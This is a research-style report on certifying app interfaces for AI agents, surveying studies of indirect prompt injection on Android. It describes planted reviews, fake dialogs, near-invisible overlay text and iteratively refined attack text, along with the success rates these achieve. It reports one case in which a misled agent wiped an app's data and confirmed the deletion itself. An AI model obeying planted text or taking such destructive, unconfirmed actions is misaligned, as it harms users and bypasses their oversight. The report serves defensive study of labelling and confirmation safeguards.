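# Should app platforms certify interfaces as safe for AI agents to operate?

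## How does an AI agent operate an app, and what would be certified?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a user's task by taking a series of actions in apps. A user might ask an agent on a phone to order a small tea for pickup or book a ride to the airport, and the agent opens the right app and works through its menus. Many agents do this as a person would, by reading the display and tapping, typing or swiping. This method needs no help from the app's developer, but it exposes the agent to everything on the display, including reviews, messages, listings and advertisements written by strangers.

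A stranger can word that text so that the agent does something its user never asked for. One proposed remedy is certification. Platforms, the companies that control operating systems, app stores or both (such as Apple, Google and Microsoft), would require developers to mark who supplied each piece of content on a screen and to keep consequential actions, such as payments, in a protected area. The platform or an outside body would then test interfaces against those requirements and publish the results.

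### One run of an agent

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a full run of an Android agent. One of its sample tasks is to check the schedule of the Nozomi 1, a Japanese express train, from Tokyo to Osaka. The user types this request into a program on a computer linked to the phone. The program takes a screenshot of the phone and draws numbered boxes over the buttons and fields in it. It then sends the labelled picture, the user's request and a list of the actions so far to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in both images and text. The model returns an action in a fixed format, such as tapping element 3. The program turns this into touch coordinates, the phone registers a tap, and a new screen appears. The program then takes another screenshot and repeats the cycle until the model reports that the task is complete, an error stops the run, or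 the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

Developers call this cycle the "agent loop", the term used in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation. The loop repeats without further input from the user.

Model makers implement the loop in slightly different ways. In OpenAI's *Computer use* guide, the model chooses among nine actions, such as click, scroll, type, drag and wait. It may return several at once, and the agent carries out all of them before taking the next screenshot. In Google's *Computer Use* documentation, the model places each click on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points laid over the screen, and the agent's software converts the position into pixels. In Google's example of a user shopping for a smart fridge, the model proposes typing a search query at a point 371 across and 470 down. On a display of 1,440 by 900 pixels, that is pixel 534 across and 423 down. The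 agent locates the search box only by these coordinates, so it clicks and types there even if the screen has changed since the screenshot.

An agent can also read the accessibility tree, the operating system's text description of what is on the screen. The tree exists for screen readers, which read displays aloud to blind people, and web browsers build one for each page. Kulikowski and More explain in *Build agent-friendly websites* that the browser's tree gives each interactive element's role (such as button), name (its label) and state (such as switched on). Screenshots are slower and more expensive to process, but they show layout, size and colour, and modern agents combine the two. Schmid points out in *Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python* that web pages embedded in apps, and games that draw their own graphics, often supply no entries for the tree. Of the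 five agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, four worked from screenshots alone.

Neither source reliably tells the agent who wrote each part of the page. A screenshot's pixels don't record that the shop's own software displayed the price while a seller typed the product description. An element's role, name and state don't identify its author either. A person knows from experience roughly which parts of a shopping page come from the shop and which come from sellers. The model has to infer this from appearance, with the user's request and the seller's text together in its input.

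### Structured actions, and why agents still use the screen

An app can also expose structured actions, which are functions that an agent calls directly instead of reading the screen and tapping. Apple's system for these is App Intents, and Android's is AppFunctions.

Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* explains how an agent can operate an app by calling its functions. The developer declares a function, such as "create a task", in the app's code and describes what it does and which details it needs. A software library writes these declarations to a file, which Android uses to index the functions on the phone. An agent searches the index, picks a function and fills in the details. For the request "Remind me to pick up my package at work today at 5 PM", the agent calls the task app's function with a title, a time and a place, without taking a screenshot or guessing where to tap.

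According to Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, AppFunctions lets the developer control which capabilities to offer. Screen operation gives control to the assistant, which can attempt whatever the interface allows a person to do.

Structured actions can still expose the model to text from people other than the user. In another of Google's examples, the user asks the agent to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent calls the email app's search function, which returns text that someone else wrote. The advantage over a screenshot is that the app can return the email as a separate item with a known origin, while a screenshot mixes it with everything around it.

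Agents fall back on operating the screen for two main reasons. The first is that "not every interaction has a dedicated integration yet", as Google's head of product for Android development writes in *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026). The post presents screen operation as a way for developers to reach agents without writing any code. Google's *Android Computer Control* guide likewise says that an app needs no changes, since the assistant navigates it by analysing screenshots.

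The other reason is that Android restricts access. An app can call its own AppFunctions, but only authorised system assistants have permission to call another app's. Even Google's Gemini cannot use an app's functions for the general public until the developer has registered the app with Google and published it through a programme that is still in preview. Independent agents therefore have few alternatives to the screen. Those that Zhang and colleagues examined had no dedicated channel for sending commands to apps, so they used one that Android provides for debugging software. Structured actions will probably take over many routine tasks, but while these two limits last, the screen is the only route into nearly every app.

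### The parties, and the checks that exist

Five parties are involved when an AI agent operates an app. The user gives the task, and the agent maker supplies the agent and often the model behind it. The app developer builds the interface, and the platform runs the operating system or the store. The fifth party is a stranger who supplies third-party content, meaning text or images that neither the user nor the developer created. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, controls Android, makes the Gemini assistant and publishes its own apps.

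*Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can publish posts, reviews and product descriptions through the ordinary channels but cannot alter the app's files or anything the operating system controls. Zhang and colleagues assume a malicious app already on the phone. Such an app can, for instance, lay text over the whole screen at 3% opacity, which is too faint for the user to notice but clear enough for the model to read. Rules for honest developers' interfaces address the first kind of attack but do little about the second, because a malicious app's developer would ignore them.

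Platforms already use app review, the check a store makes before it lists or updates an app, to keep out bad apps. Apple uses both people and AI for it, as MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) reports, and rejects submissions that break its written guidelines. But a reviewer sees the app as the developer submitted it. A product description that misleads an agent may appear months later, and no store reviews it as part of the app.

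A permission is the user's consent for an app to use some function or data on the device, usually given in a box that the operating system displays. Android also requires permission for agents, and asks the user for it the first time an assistant tries to operate an app through Computer Control. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* promises that Gemini can reach only the apps its user has allowed. This limits where a misdirected agent can do damage, but it doesn't filter the text inside an app, so an assistant allowed into a shopping app can also read every seller's listing.

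### How a stranger's text misdirects an agent

Indirect prompt injection is the practice of hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, to make the agent do something the user did not ask for. It is "indirect" because the attacker never addresses the agent, and it is the user who sends the agent to the content. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a set of safety tests for Android agents, uses the term *environmental injection* for the same practice on phones. The attacker does not change the user's request or the agent's own instructions, but plants text in emails, SMS messages, web pages, social media posts or files that the agent will come across during an ordinary task.

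Apple's *Secure your app*, a session at the company's 2026 developer conference, explains the mechanism with an imaginary social network for tea drinkers. A user asks the app's agent to organise a tea party, and the agent consults the user's calendar. Anyone can send the user a calendar invitation, so an attacker sends one containing instructions to delete the user's data. The model treats the invitation as part of the context for planning the party.

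The presenters then divide the effects of a successful injection into two kinds. In data poisoning, the agent takes the kind of action the user wanted, but the attacker changes its details. In Apple's example, a user wants to send a message to their mother, but an injected instruction makes the agent send it to the attacker. In action poisoning, the attacker changes which action the agent takes. For example, the user asks only for a summary of an email, but the agent opens a malicious web page and sends the attacker the email's contents as part of the page's address.

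The two cases need different safeguards. A rule that blocks unexpected kinds of action would catch the second, because summarizing doesn't require opening a strange web page. It would miss the first, because the user did ask to send a message. Only a check on the recipient would catch that, either by software that can determine who the recipient should be or by a user who reads the name before approving the message.

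Apple also describes an attack that begins with a seemingly harmless action, setting a kitchen timer. A timer can have a label, and an injection can make the agent write the attacker's instructions there. When the user later asks for a list of timers, those instructions return to the model from the user's own timer app, where they look like the user's own note. A mark on the original post showing that a stranger wrote it would not automatically carry over to the timer. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on marking content where it first appears.

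No one has fully solved this problem. Apple calls it "an active research area" and advises developers to assess how exposed their app is and reduce the risk. OpenAI tells developers to treat screenshots, page text and emails as untrusted, and to count only the user's direct instructions as permission. That principle is sound, but the agent still has to work out who wrote which words on the screen.

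### The agent, the app or the interface

Certification could attach to three different things, and public discussion tends to run them together.

A certificate for the agent would cover the program that reads and taps, assessing how often planted text deceives it and whether it asks before spending money. Most current activity concerns the agent. In May 2026, MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* (2026) relayed a report that Apple was designing a system to admit apps with AI agents to its store while keeping its security and privacy standards. In early December, Apple was still considering a separate store for agents, according to AppleInsider's *Apple is still considering an App Store for AI agents* (2026). Google wants its own security and privacy practices to become the industry standard for every AI assistant on Android.

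A certificate for the app as a whole would cover the developer's product, including how it stores data and protects its connections. Such certificates already exist. The Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* announces a public list of apps that have earned MASA, a security certification for mobile apps, and mentions AI work still in development. An app can deserve such a certificate and still display a hostile review, because the developer built it to display reviews.

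A certificate for the interface would cover what the app presents to an agent. A tester would check whether the screen labels third-party content in a form that software can read, and whether such content can imitate or trigger a payment button. This is the kind of certification considered in this report. One well-built interface could protect every agent that visits it, but that protection depends on agents heeding the labels.

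As of early December 2026, no platform is known to certify interfaces in this sense. Google has come closest, with several programmes on how apps present themselves to agents. *AEP guidelines overview*, which lists the requirements of Google's Apps Experience Program, asks participating apps to let agents such as Gemini discover and invoke their core features. In October 2026, *Build and manage Connected Apps in one place* (Mistry and Lowe, 2026) announced a platform on which developers build and track apps for Gemini and Google Search. *Google Opens Connected Apps Preview For AI Mode & Gemini* (Southern, 2026) reports that the policy for these connected apps forbids misleading descriptions meant to get agents to pick an app. The rule applies to the developer's description of the app, but not to text from strangers that appears on its screens.

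The closest thing to an actual test of interfaces is Lighthouse, the automated web page checker in Google's Chrome browser, which now has a category for agents. According to Google's *Lighthouse agentic browsing scoring*, it checks that every interactive element has a name that software can read, that the accessibility tree is well formed, and that the layout is stable, since a late-loading advertisement can move a button after an agent locates it but before it clicks. The developer gets a ratio of checks passed but no certificate. These checks test whether an agent can operate the page, not whether the page contains hostile text. A shopping page with an injected instruction in a customer review could therefore pass every check, and the agent would still receive the instruction through the accessibility tree.

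## What happens when strangers' text appears on the agent's screen?

A hostile review does no harm unless an agent acts on it. Several research groups have planted text on the screens of Android apps to find out how often agents act on such text. The *Hijacking JARVIS* group built one of these tests, AgentHazard, and describes how in *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025). The group presented the results at MobiSys, a mobile computing conference, in June 2026.

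### Ten tokens in an honest app

AgentHazard assumes the same kind of attacker as *Hijacking JARVIS*, one who can write only where strangers can already write. Liu and colleagues simulated this with a program that waits for a chosen screen and replaces the text of an existing element with the attacker's text. The program changes both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, so the agent receives the same words whichever it reads. In one example, the user wants to view a note, and the program replaces a file name in the list with an invitation to click there to enable viewing. The planted texts average about ten tokens (the word fragments language models process), or seven to eight English words.

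In the live half of the test, an agent carries out 122 tasks in 12 apps from start to finish and encounters one planted text in each. Software checks whether the agent takes the wrong action that the testers chose in advance, either tapping a particular spot or abandoning the task. The misleading rate is the share of runs in which it does. Liu and colleagues report on the project's website that the static half holds more than 3,000 scenarios from 33 commercial apps. In each scenario, the agent receives one saved screen and chooses one action. This is much faster, but it gives the agent no chance to correct itself.

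Planted text misled agents in an average of 42.0% of live runs and 36.1% of static ones. On average, the agents' completion rate for live tasks fell from 30.8% to 17.2%. UI-TARS-1.5, a commercial agent specially trained to operate interfaces, took the wrong action in 8.8% of runs, and its task success fell by 2.9 percentage points. The other five agents' rates of wrong actions ranged from 31.8% to 59.0%, depending on the model behind them. Liu and colleagues suspect that UI-TARS-1.5 learned to choose elements more by type than by wording. They base this on a single agent, however, and in their own experiment ordinary interface training made a small model easier to mislead.

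AgentHazard tested models from 2024 and 2025, and its live average mostly reflects the older ones. Ten of the thirteen combinations of agent and model used 2024 versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. The static half includes more models from 2025, and some were misled much less often. Averaged over the different ways of reading the screen, the misleading rate was 53.9% for GPT-4o, 17.5% for GPT-5 and 13.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.

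The risk also depends on how an agent reads the screen. GPT-5 followed planted text in 11.5% of cases with only the accessibility tree, 16.6% with only the screenshot and 24.5% with both. GPT-4o showed the same pattern at higher rates, while Claude Sonnet 4 did no worse with both than with the tree alone. Combining the two sources, as modern agents do, can therefore raise the risk as well as the agent's success rate. Filters help only a little, because the planted text resembles the content around it. Liu and colleagues report a detection rate of 37.9% for their texts, compared with 98.3% for the pop-up windows used in earlier studies.

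In one run, a user asked Aria UI, an agent running on GPT-4o, to delete certain recipes from an app named Broccoli. The agent came across planted text stating that the task was infeasible. It concluded that something was wrong with the app, opened Android's settings, cleared all of Broccoli's data and confirmed the deletion on its own, so the user lost every recipe. Liu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration and call it extreme. Most successful attacks ended in a wrong tap or an abandoned task.

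The case still matters for any plan to put consequential actions in a protected area. The attacker's text didn't mention deletion, and the damage happened in the system settings, outside the app that displayed the text. The confirmation step gave no protection because the agent completed it on the user's behalf.

### From wrong taps to real harm

A wrong tap may not harm the user, so the rate at which agents are misled is a poor measure of damage. *MobileWorldSafety*, from August 2026, measures damage more directly. It has 142 tasks in 13 Android apps, each with a specific possible harm, such as sending an email to the attacker's address or passing on a malicious link. After each run, a program checks the phone for that harm. An AI judge decides unclear cases, and it agreed with human reviewers in 92.1% of the 76 cases used to check it. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out all or part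 of the planted instruction. Runs in which the agent never reached the planted text do not count.

| Model | Runs that reached the text (of 142) | Runs that followed it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 130 | 87 | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 124 | 64 | 51.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 118 | 58 | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 57 | 47.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 106 | 47 | 44.3% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 36 | 40.4% |

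Gemini 3 Pro reached the planted text most often and also followed it most often. The last two models in the table, which were trained to operate interfaces, had the lowest rates. The researchers attribute this largely to clumsiness. But their scoring already excludes runs that never reached the text, so clumsiness explains the remaining gap only if these models reached the text on easier tasks or also bungled the attacker's instructions. Either is possible. Nothing in the table suggests that more capable models resist planted text better.

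The success of an attack also depended on the channel. Instructions in emails and text messages worked well against all four general-purpose models, perhaps because a direct message carries some authority. Instructions in the structured replies that software tools return to an agent worked least well against every model. This is modest evidence for preferring structured actions to screen operation, though some attacks still succeeded.

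The researchers also tried the simplest defence, a standing instruction to treat content in the environment as untrusted. It cut the attack success rate from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Much of the gain came from agents that gave up on the user's task. With Qwen3.5, the number of runs in which the agent resisted the attack but didn't finish the task rose from 2 to 20. A general warning still leaves the agent to work out which text on the screen to distrust.

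A dishonest seller may try a subtler attack, letting the agent finish its shopping but getting it to choose the seller's product. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested this form of data poisoning with 1,000 clean cases and 36,672 altered ones from ten shopping, food and travel apps, three of them simulated. In a typical task, the user wants the cheapest or best-rated option, and one listing carries deceptive content. In the commercial apps, that content steered 45.8% of choices to the attacker's item.

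Meanwhile, the agent chose an item in 72.4% of runs, up from 42.0%. A tester who checked only whether agents finish their tasks would have concluded that the hostile listings helped. Some of the deceptive content was inside product images, so a scheme that marks only the source of text would miss it.

*MIRAGE* (2026) reports lower figures from a similar test. Its planted posts and comments misled five models in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases across ten popular apps, and the risk was greater in apps that show more user-generated content.

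### Attackers who revise their text

AgentHazard and *MobileWorldSafety* fix their planted texts in advance. A real attacker can try one wording, see it fail and write another. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system called MobileProbe that automates this process. The system watches a particular agent carry out a task, picks a screen where the agent is about to make an important decision, and writes text to suit that screen. It then revises the text according to the agent's reaction, with a limit of 15 trials per task. The final version is ordinary fixed text that an attacker could publish as a message or a listing.

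The researchers prepared 83 attacks in 12 apps. In the 44 text attacks, the hostile text appears as a stranger's content in a legitimate app. The other 39 are dialog attacks, which use a fake dialog box inside a repackaged app, such as an unofficial ad-free copy. A text attack counts as successful only if it achieves its whole aim, such as getting the agent to send private data to the attacker. A dialog attack succeeds when the agent accepts the dialog. For comparison, they adapted AgentHazard's old texts to the 44 text attacks.

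| Agent | AgentHazard's texts | MobileProbe's texts | MobileProbe's fake dialogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.6% | 81.8% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with UI-Ins-7B | 10.6% | 78.0% | 95.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 40.9% | 78.8% | 92.3% |

Jin and colleagues report an overall success rate of 85% to 86% for each agent across honest and hostile apps combined. For a stranger's text in an honest app, the rate is about 80%.

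The old texts did badly partly because their writers had other apps and tasks in mind. Rehearsal partly explains why the revised texts did better, since the attacker could test them against the same agent on the same task. The attacker needed about eight trials on average to succeed against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and without the revision step, the overall success rate against that model fell from 85.1% to 28.5%. Rehearsal is realistic for a popular agent and a common task, because the attacker can use the agent too, but it is less realistic for unusual requests.

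The user may not notice that an attack has succeeded. The researchers found that, on tasks it could normally complete, Gemini 3.1 Pro still finished the user's task in 68.1% of the runs where an attack succeeded in stealing or altering data. For example, an order would arrive as expected, but the agent would also have forwarded a private message.

MobileProbe also exposed a weakness in tests that plant the text in a fixed position. When a human expert chose the position in advance, Gemini 3.1 Pro's route missed the text in 13.3% of tasks and the weaker GUI-Owl's in 22.9%. A careless tester would record those runs as safe. Choosing the position after observing each agent's usual route reduced the misses to 4.8% and 6.0%. Anyone who certifies interfaces by running agents through them would face the same problem.

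### Do newer models resist better?

The groups used different models, tasks and definitions of success, so their figures do not form a trend. Comparisons within a single test are more informative, but they conflict. In AgentHazard, GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of indirect prompt injection across many kinds of agent, shows no steady improvement across OpenAI's models. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of cases and against the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, but the lowest rate was 8.4%, against the small GPT-5-Nano.

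Step-by-step reasoning can make an agent more likely to follow planted instructions. In *MobileWorldSafety*, Gemini 3 Flash followed them in 57.9% of runs when it reasoned step by step and in 51.2% when it did not. With reasoning, it gave up less often when it met a suspicious instruction and more often carried out part of it. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons more may try to reconcile the attacker's instruction with the user's request instead of rejecting it.

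The best recent results come from Anthropic. In February 2026 the company published figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat summarised. On tasks that involve operating a screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Opus 5, a later model, did much better in browsers. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8.

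These figures suggest that resistance comes more from work on this weakness than from general ability. If other developers match these results, marks on interfaces will have fewer failures to prevent. But the browser result applies to Anthropic's own software, and neither *MobileWorldSafety* nor MobileProbe included Opus 5. Platforms also have to plan for weaker agents. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which is small enough to run on a phone, was misled by AgentHazard's old texts almost four times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

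### When the app itself is hostile

In most of these experiments, the app's developer is honest and only a stranger's content is hostile. A shop's app stores each product description under a seller's account, so its developer knows who supplied the text and could tell the agent. Liu and colleagues want operating systems to make this possible. The proposal to certify interfaces depends on developers having this information and a reason to report it truthfully.

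A hostile app has no such developer. Whoever builds a fake button can also label it as genuine, and a repackaged app can copy the original's marks along with its logo. MobileProbe's fake dialogs are examples of hostile-app attacks, as are the attacks in *When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026). In the 2026 paper's experiments, the attacker adds misleading text and a decoy button to an app, then publishes it. The attacker does not know what users will later ask their agents to do, and the text stays the same throughout.

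The added content exploits differences between what an agent reads and what a person sees. Some of it is in the accessibility tree, which most people never encounter, some is on a part of the screen covered by the front camera, and some is nearly the same colour as the background. Li and colleagues ran 546 tasks in 13 apps with five agents and three models: GPT-4o, Qwen3.5-Flash and Gemma 4 E4B. On saved screens, the agents chose the decoy as their first action in 77.4% of cases on average. In working apps, they tapped it within five steps in 67.2% of cases. The decoys were harmless, so the figures measure only how often agents were misdirected.

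Newer models again had no clear advantage. On the live versions of the original tasks, Qwen3.5-Flash did worse than the much older GPT-4o in four of the five agents. In a separate trial with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the live misleading rate on requests that the apps could fulfil rose from 43.3% at the lowest reasoning setting to 79.1% at the highest.

A user watching the agent work would probably not catch the problem. The researchers showed screenshots with the faint text to 186 people, and 88.7% reported nothing unusual. The others mentioned things like a missing back button, but nobody noticed the text. Even after learning where to look, 37.1% could not see it. Nine more people used the app on their own phones. None noticed the text, and only two could faintly make it out afterwards.

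A malicious app can attack an agent by interfering with another app that the agent is using on the same phone. In their July 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues devised seven such attacks and tried each one 20 times against each of five agents. Every agent was vulnerable to at least six. In one attack, the malicious app covered WeChat, a messaging and payment app, with an imitation of its login page. All five agents tried to enter the user's credentials there in all 20 trials.

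Accurate marks in WeChat would not have helped, because the agent was looking at another app's page. Some of the attacks did not depend on the interface. One altered the screenshot after the phone had saved it and before the agent's software collected it, so it could remove or forge any mark in the picture. Others captured the text that agents typed.

The study shows that these attacks are possible, but not how common or reliable they would be in ordinary use. For the faint text laid over the screen, for instance, the researchers tested only whether models could read a harmless phrase, not whether they would obey an instruction. All six models read the phrase in at least 18 of 20 trials. Several attacks also require the user to have granted the malicious app special permissions. The study tested independent agents controlled from a computer, so the results may not carry over to assistants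 built into the phone, or to iPhones, where apps cannot draw over one another in this way.

Zhang and colleagues point out that Android gives independent agents no trusted sign that a system dialog is genuine. They also doubt that asking the user to confirm risky actions is enough if the model decides which actions are risky, since the attacker controls what the model sees. They propose instead to base confirmation on what the action does, such as sending money, regardless of what the screen shows. They add that people who install apps only from well-vetted stores face less risk. Because a hostile developer's own marks are worthless, protection against a hostile app has to come from the app store's vetting and the operating system's isolation of apps.

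## What would an agent-safe interface have to declare?

Several research groups have proposed ways for the developer of an honest app to tell agents which text on its screens came from strangers. Liu and colleagues ask operating systems to let developers attach source and permission data to each interface element. Zhang and colleagues, who worry more about malicious apps, suggest cryptographically signed interface elements and a protected environment for security-critical dialogs. Both groups describe the idea in a sentence or two and don't specify a format. The most developed version, *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), relies on web page owners to label the regions that strangers can write to, and hides those regions from the model that chooses actions. Nikolić and colleagues consider this a reasonable request because owners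 know which components display other people's content.

An agent-safe interface could follow three conventions. A provenance mark is a machine-readable label on an interface element that identifies who supplied its content: the system, the app or a third party. An effect label classifies the result of pressing a control as harmless, reversible or consequential. A trusted action zone is a part of the interface where the user confirms consequential actions. The operating system draws or guards this zone, and other content cannot imitate it.

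Suppose a user tells an agent to order a vegetable curry from Saffron House, delivered to their home, for no more than $15. The agent opens a delivery app and goes to the restaurant's page.

| On the screen | Who supplied it | Provenance mark | Effect of pressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock and battery level | Operating system | System | Harmless |
| Dish names, descriptions and prices | The restaurant | Third party | Harmless (opens a larger picture) |
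| "Add to basket" button | App developer | App | Reversible |
| Customer reviews | Customers | Third party | Harmless (opens the full review) |
| Advertisement | An advertiser | Third party | Consequential (the developer cannot vouch for what opens) |
| "Pay $13" button | App developer, but the restaurant sets the price | App for "Pay", third party for the amount | Consequential |

The menu looks like part of the app, but neither the user nor the developer wrote it. *Prismata* (Villa and colleagues, 2026), a system that limits what web agents can do on a page, sorts strangers' content into user content such as reviews, hosted-party content such as sellers' listings, and external content such as advertisements. The restaurant is a hosted party, and a platform might want to trust it more than an anonymous reviewer because the restaurant has an account and a contract with the delivery company.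 *Prismata* assumes that an attack can come through any of the three types of content.

### Marking who supplied the content

The operating system can mark system elements itself because it draws them. It cannot tell app content, such as a pay button, from third-party content, such as reviews, because both reach it from the same app. The developer has to label these, which need not take much work. *Secure-CUA* (2026), which presents an agent that shields its decisions from untrusted content, uses short handwritten rules to label web content. One rule labels the body of every comment on a site "untrusted".

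Developers also need a definition of user-generated content that settles awkward cases. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) counts a region as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can cause it to display different content. This covers more than the words users type. The time on a forum post counts because the user chose when to post, while the word "created" in front of it does not. On the delivery screen, the developer wrote "Pay" but the restaurant can change the "$13", so a single mark for the whole button would be wrong. The definition includes some content that could never carry an instruction, but two people who apply it should reach the same answer, which a certifier would need.

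The accessibility tree is the natural place to store the mark, next to each element's role, name and state. On Android, each entry already identifies the app that supplied it. Ahn and Lee (2026) point out in *From Observations to Authorized Actions* that this does not show who wrote the text. They also tested WebView, the component apps use to display web pages, with a page that contained a frame from a different address, as pages with advertisements often do. The browser had both addresses, but the accessibility data they inspected identified only the host app. If the delivery app displays its advertisements this way, the agent receives them under the delivery app's name.

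Ahn and Lee built a prototype in which a modified browser supplies the missing address. In 24 trials, a live agent selected nothing from a disallowed source. The prototype does not yet prove that the record came from the browser, so a finished version would need a secure channel between the browser and the operating system.

An agent that works from screenshots does not automatically receive the marks in the accessibility tree. The software around the model would have to match each mark to an area of the screenshot and then outline or cover that area. A web developer can also remove a visible element from the tree or attach it to a different parent without hiding it on the page, so a platform needs a rule for content without a mark.

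Seip and colleagues argue for distrust by default. Their system, SA-CUA, starts with the content area of the screen covered and uncovers only what its rules identify as trusted. If a rule is forgotten, the agent may be unable to read a button, but it won't see strangers' text. In tests with the model Qwen3.8-27B, their labelling exposed none of the strangers' free text. When the model was asked to pick out the untrusted regions itself, it missed 44.1% of that text. Owners who label their own pages should do better than a model inferring the labels.

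Under distrust by default, an agent that followed the convention would find most screens in existing apps blank until developers added marks. This would give developers a strong reason to add marks, but also a reason to mark too much as their own.

Typing "System message: payment failed" in a review does not change the review's mark, as long as the developer's code sets the mark from the database field and ignores the wording. A dishonest developer can mark anything as app content, but not as system content. The agent must treat third-party text as information, never as an instruction, and keep the mark attached when it copies the text elsewhere, as in Apple's example of the poisoned timer label. It is uncertain whether models do this reliably, so SA-CUA enforces the separation in software before the model sees the screen.

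### Labelling what a control does

The developer would also set effect labels, because only the developer knows what the code behind a button does. The label could go in the accessibility tree with the button's role and name.

Reversible actions are hard to separate from consequential ones. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), which classifies the effects of operating a mobile interface, distinguishes actions that the user can reverse completely from those that leave something behind, such as a notification or a confirmation email. It classifies effects on other people separately. Both reversibility and effects on others matter when an agent orders food, because the user may be able to cancel and get a refund, but the restaurant may already have started cooking. A cautious standard would call an action reversible only if the user can undo it in the same app, without leaving a trace or affecting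 anyone else.

The same control can also have different effects. "Order again" might fill the basket in one delivery app and immediately charge the stored card in another. Within a single app, it might do either, depending on whether the user has switched on one-tap payment. The developer would have to update the label whenever the effect changed.

A stranger who can only post text cannot alter an effect label, but the developer can and has a motive to do so. Labeling an action as consequential may trigger a confirmation step, where some customers give up. A developer could label "Pay" as reversible, arguing that refunds exist.

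The operating system can catch part of this. It can detect when an app calls the phone's payment service or asks to send a text message, and it could apply the consequential label regardless of what the developer wrote. But it cannot detect when the delivery company's server charges a stored card. *AOHP* (2026), which describes a version of Android redesigned for agents, has the same difficulty. It acknowledges that the system depends on accurate side-effect labels and proposes supplementing app developers' descriptions with automatic inference.

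An agent should treat a control without a label as consequential. It also has to check where its tap will land. Seip and colleagues note that a click's effect depends on what is under the pointer. SA-CUA therefore treats all clicking and typing as consequential and blocks both in untrusted regions. The agent then could not click an advertisement there that was designed to look like a pay button. Effect labels would allow a looser policy, in which the agent could open a full review but not follow an advertisement.

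### Reserving a place for confirmation

When the agent presses "Pay", the app would send the payee, the amount and the delivery address as separate items to the operating system, which would display them in its own panel. The developer would choose which items to send but would not control the layout, and no review or advertisement could appear there. A restaurant could still choose a hostile name, such as "Free trial, press confirm", so the panel would need to keep names short and mark them as third-party content.

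Appearance alone cannot show that the zone is genuine, because a malicious app can copy the panel exactly, as the fake WeChat login page copied the real one. The operating system would have to signal to the agent's software, through a channel apps cannot access, that a genuine zone is open. The signed elements that Zhang and colleagues suggest could do this.

The zone must also distinguish the user's taps from the agent's, or an agent could approve its own mistake, as one did in the Broccoli case. Liu and colleagues say that current systems have no way to tell human actions from an agent's, and they recommend separate permissions for agents.

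### When may the agent act without asking?

With marks and labels in place, a platform could require confirmation for a consequential action whenever third-party content influenced the choice of action or its details. Action poisoning targets the choice, while data poisoning targets the details.

Suppose a reviewer on the Saffron House page writes that orders only go through with a family platter. If the agent adds the platter, a stranger has influenced the payment details, so the trusted zone opens and the user sees an item they never asked for. The advertisement might instead contain a notice that checkout has moved. If the agent follows it, a stranger has influenced the choice of action, and the agent has to stop.

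Once an agent has read a review, no simple inspection shows whether the review changed its decision. A platform could assume that everything the agent has read influenced it. Ahn and Lee tried this at the level of whole apps. Their monitor recorded which apps the agent had recently read and withheld actions such as sending a message if any of those apps was untrusted. The version that took its list from the operating system's log blocked every attack in the tested runs. It also withheld harmless messages that the agent tried to send after reading untrusted content, and its records carried over into a later, clean task.

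That approach would require confirmation for every order on the delivery screen, because the agent has to read the menu to order a dish. Seip and colleagues warn that people who face repeated security prompts start to approve them without checking.

SA-CUA avoids many of these prompts by dividing the work between two models. The planner chooses the actions but receives the screen with untrusted regions covered. A second model receives the whole screen but cannot act. The planner can send it a narrow query, such as one for the price of a dish, and gets back a sealed answer. The planner can pass that answer on to the user, but cannot read it or use it in a consequential action until the system has endorsed it.

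Before the system endorses an answer, a component that has never seen it works out from trusted sources what the answer should be, and fixed software compares the two. In the researchers' example, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. If that name matches the one the component worked out, the planner may use it. The system never asks a model whether the post's answer looks right, because a hostile answer could include text that persuades the model to accept it. An attacker can make the comparison fail but cannot get a value of their choice accepted.

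For the curry, the user's request supplies the expected values. If Saffron House lists a "vegetable curry" at $13, the name matches, the price is under the limit, and the agent can pay without asking. If the restaurant renames the dish "vegetable curry, add family platter", the match fails and the agent asks the user. Strictly speaking, the menu influenced the payment in both cases, because a mismatch could block it. The rule therefore needs to be loosened to let third-party content block an action but not redirect it.

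No attack succeeded against SA-CUA in the researchers' tests. It completed 86.2% of one set of tasks that combined web pages with desktop programs, while CaMeL-CUA, an earlier design whose planner never sees the screen, completed 18.5%. Both used Qwen3.8-27B. The results assume that the user has already listed which sites and contacts to trust and that those sites' operators are honest.

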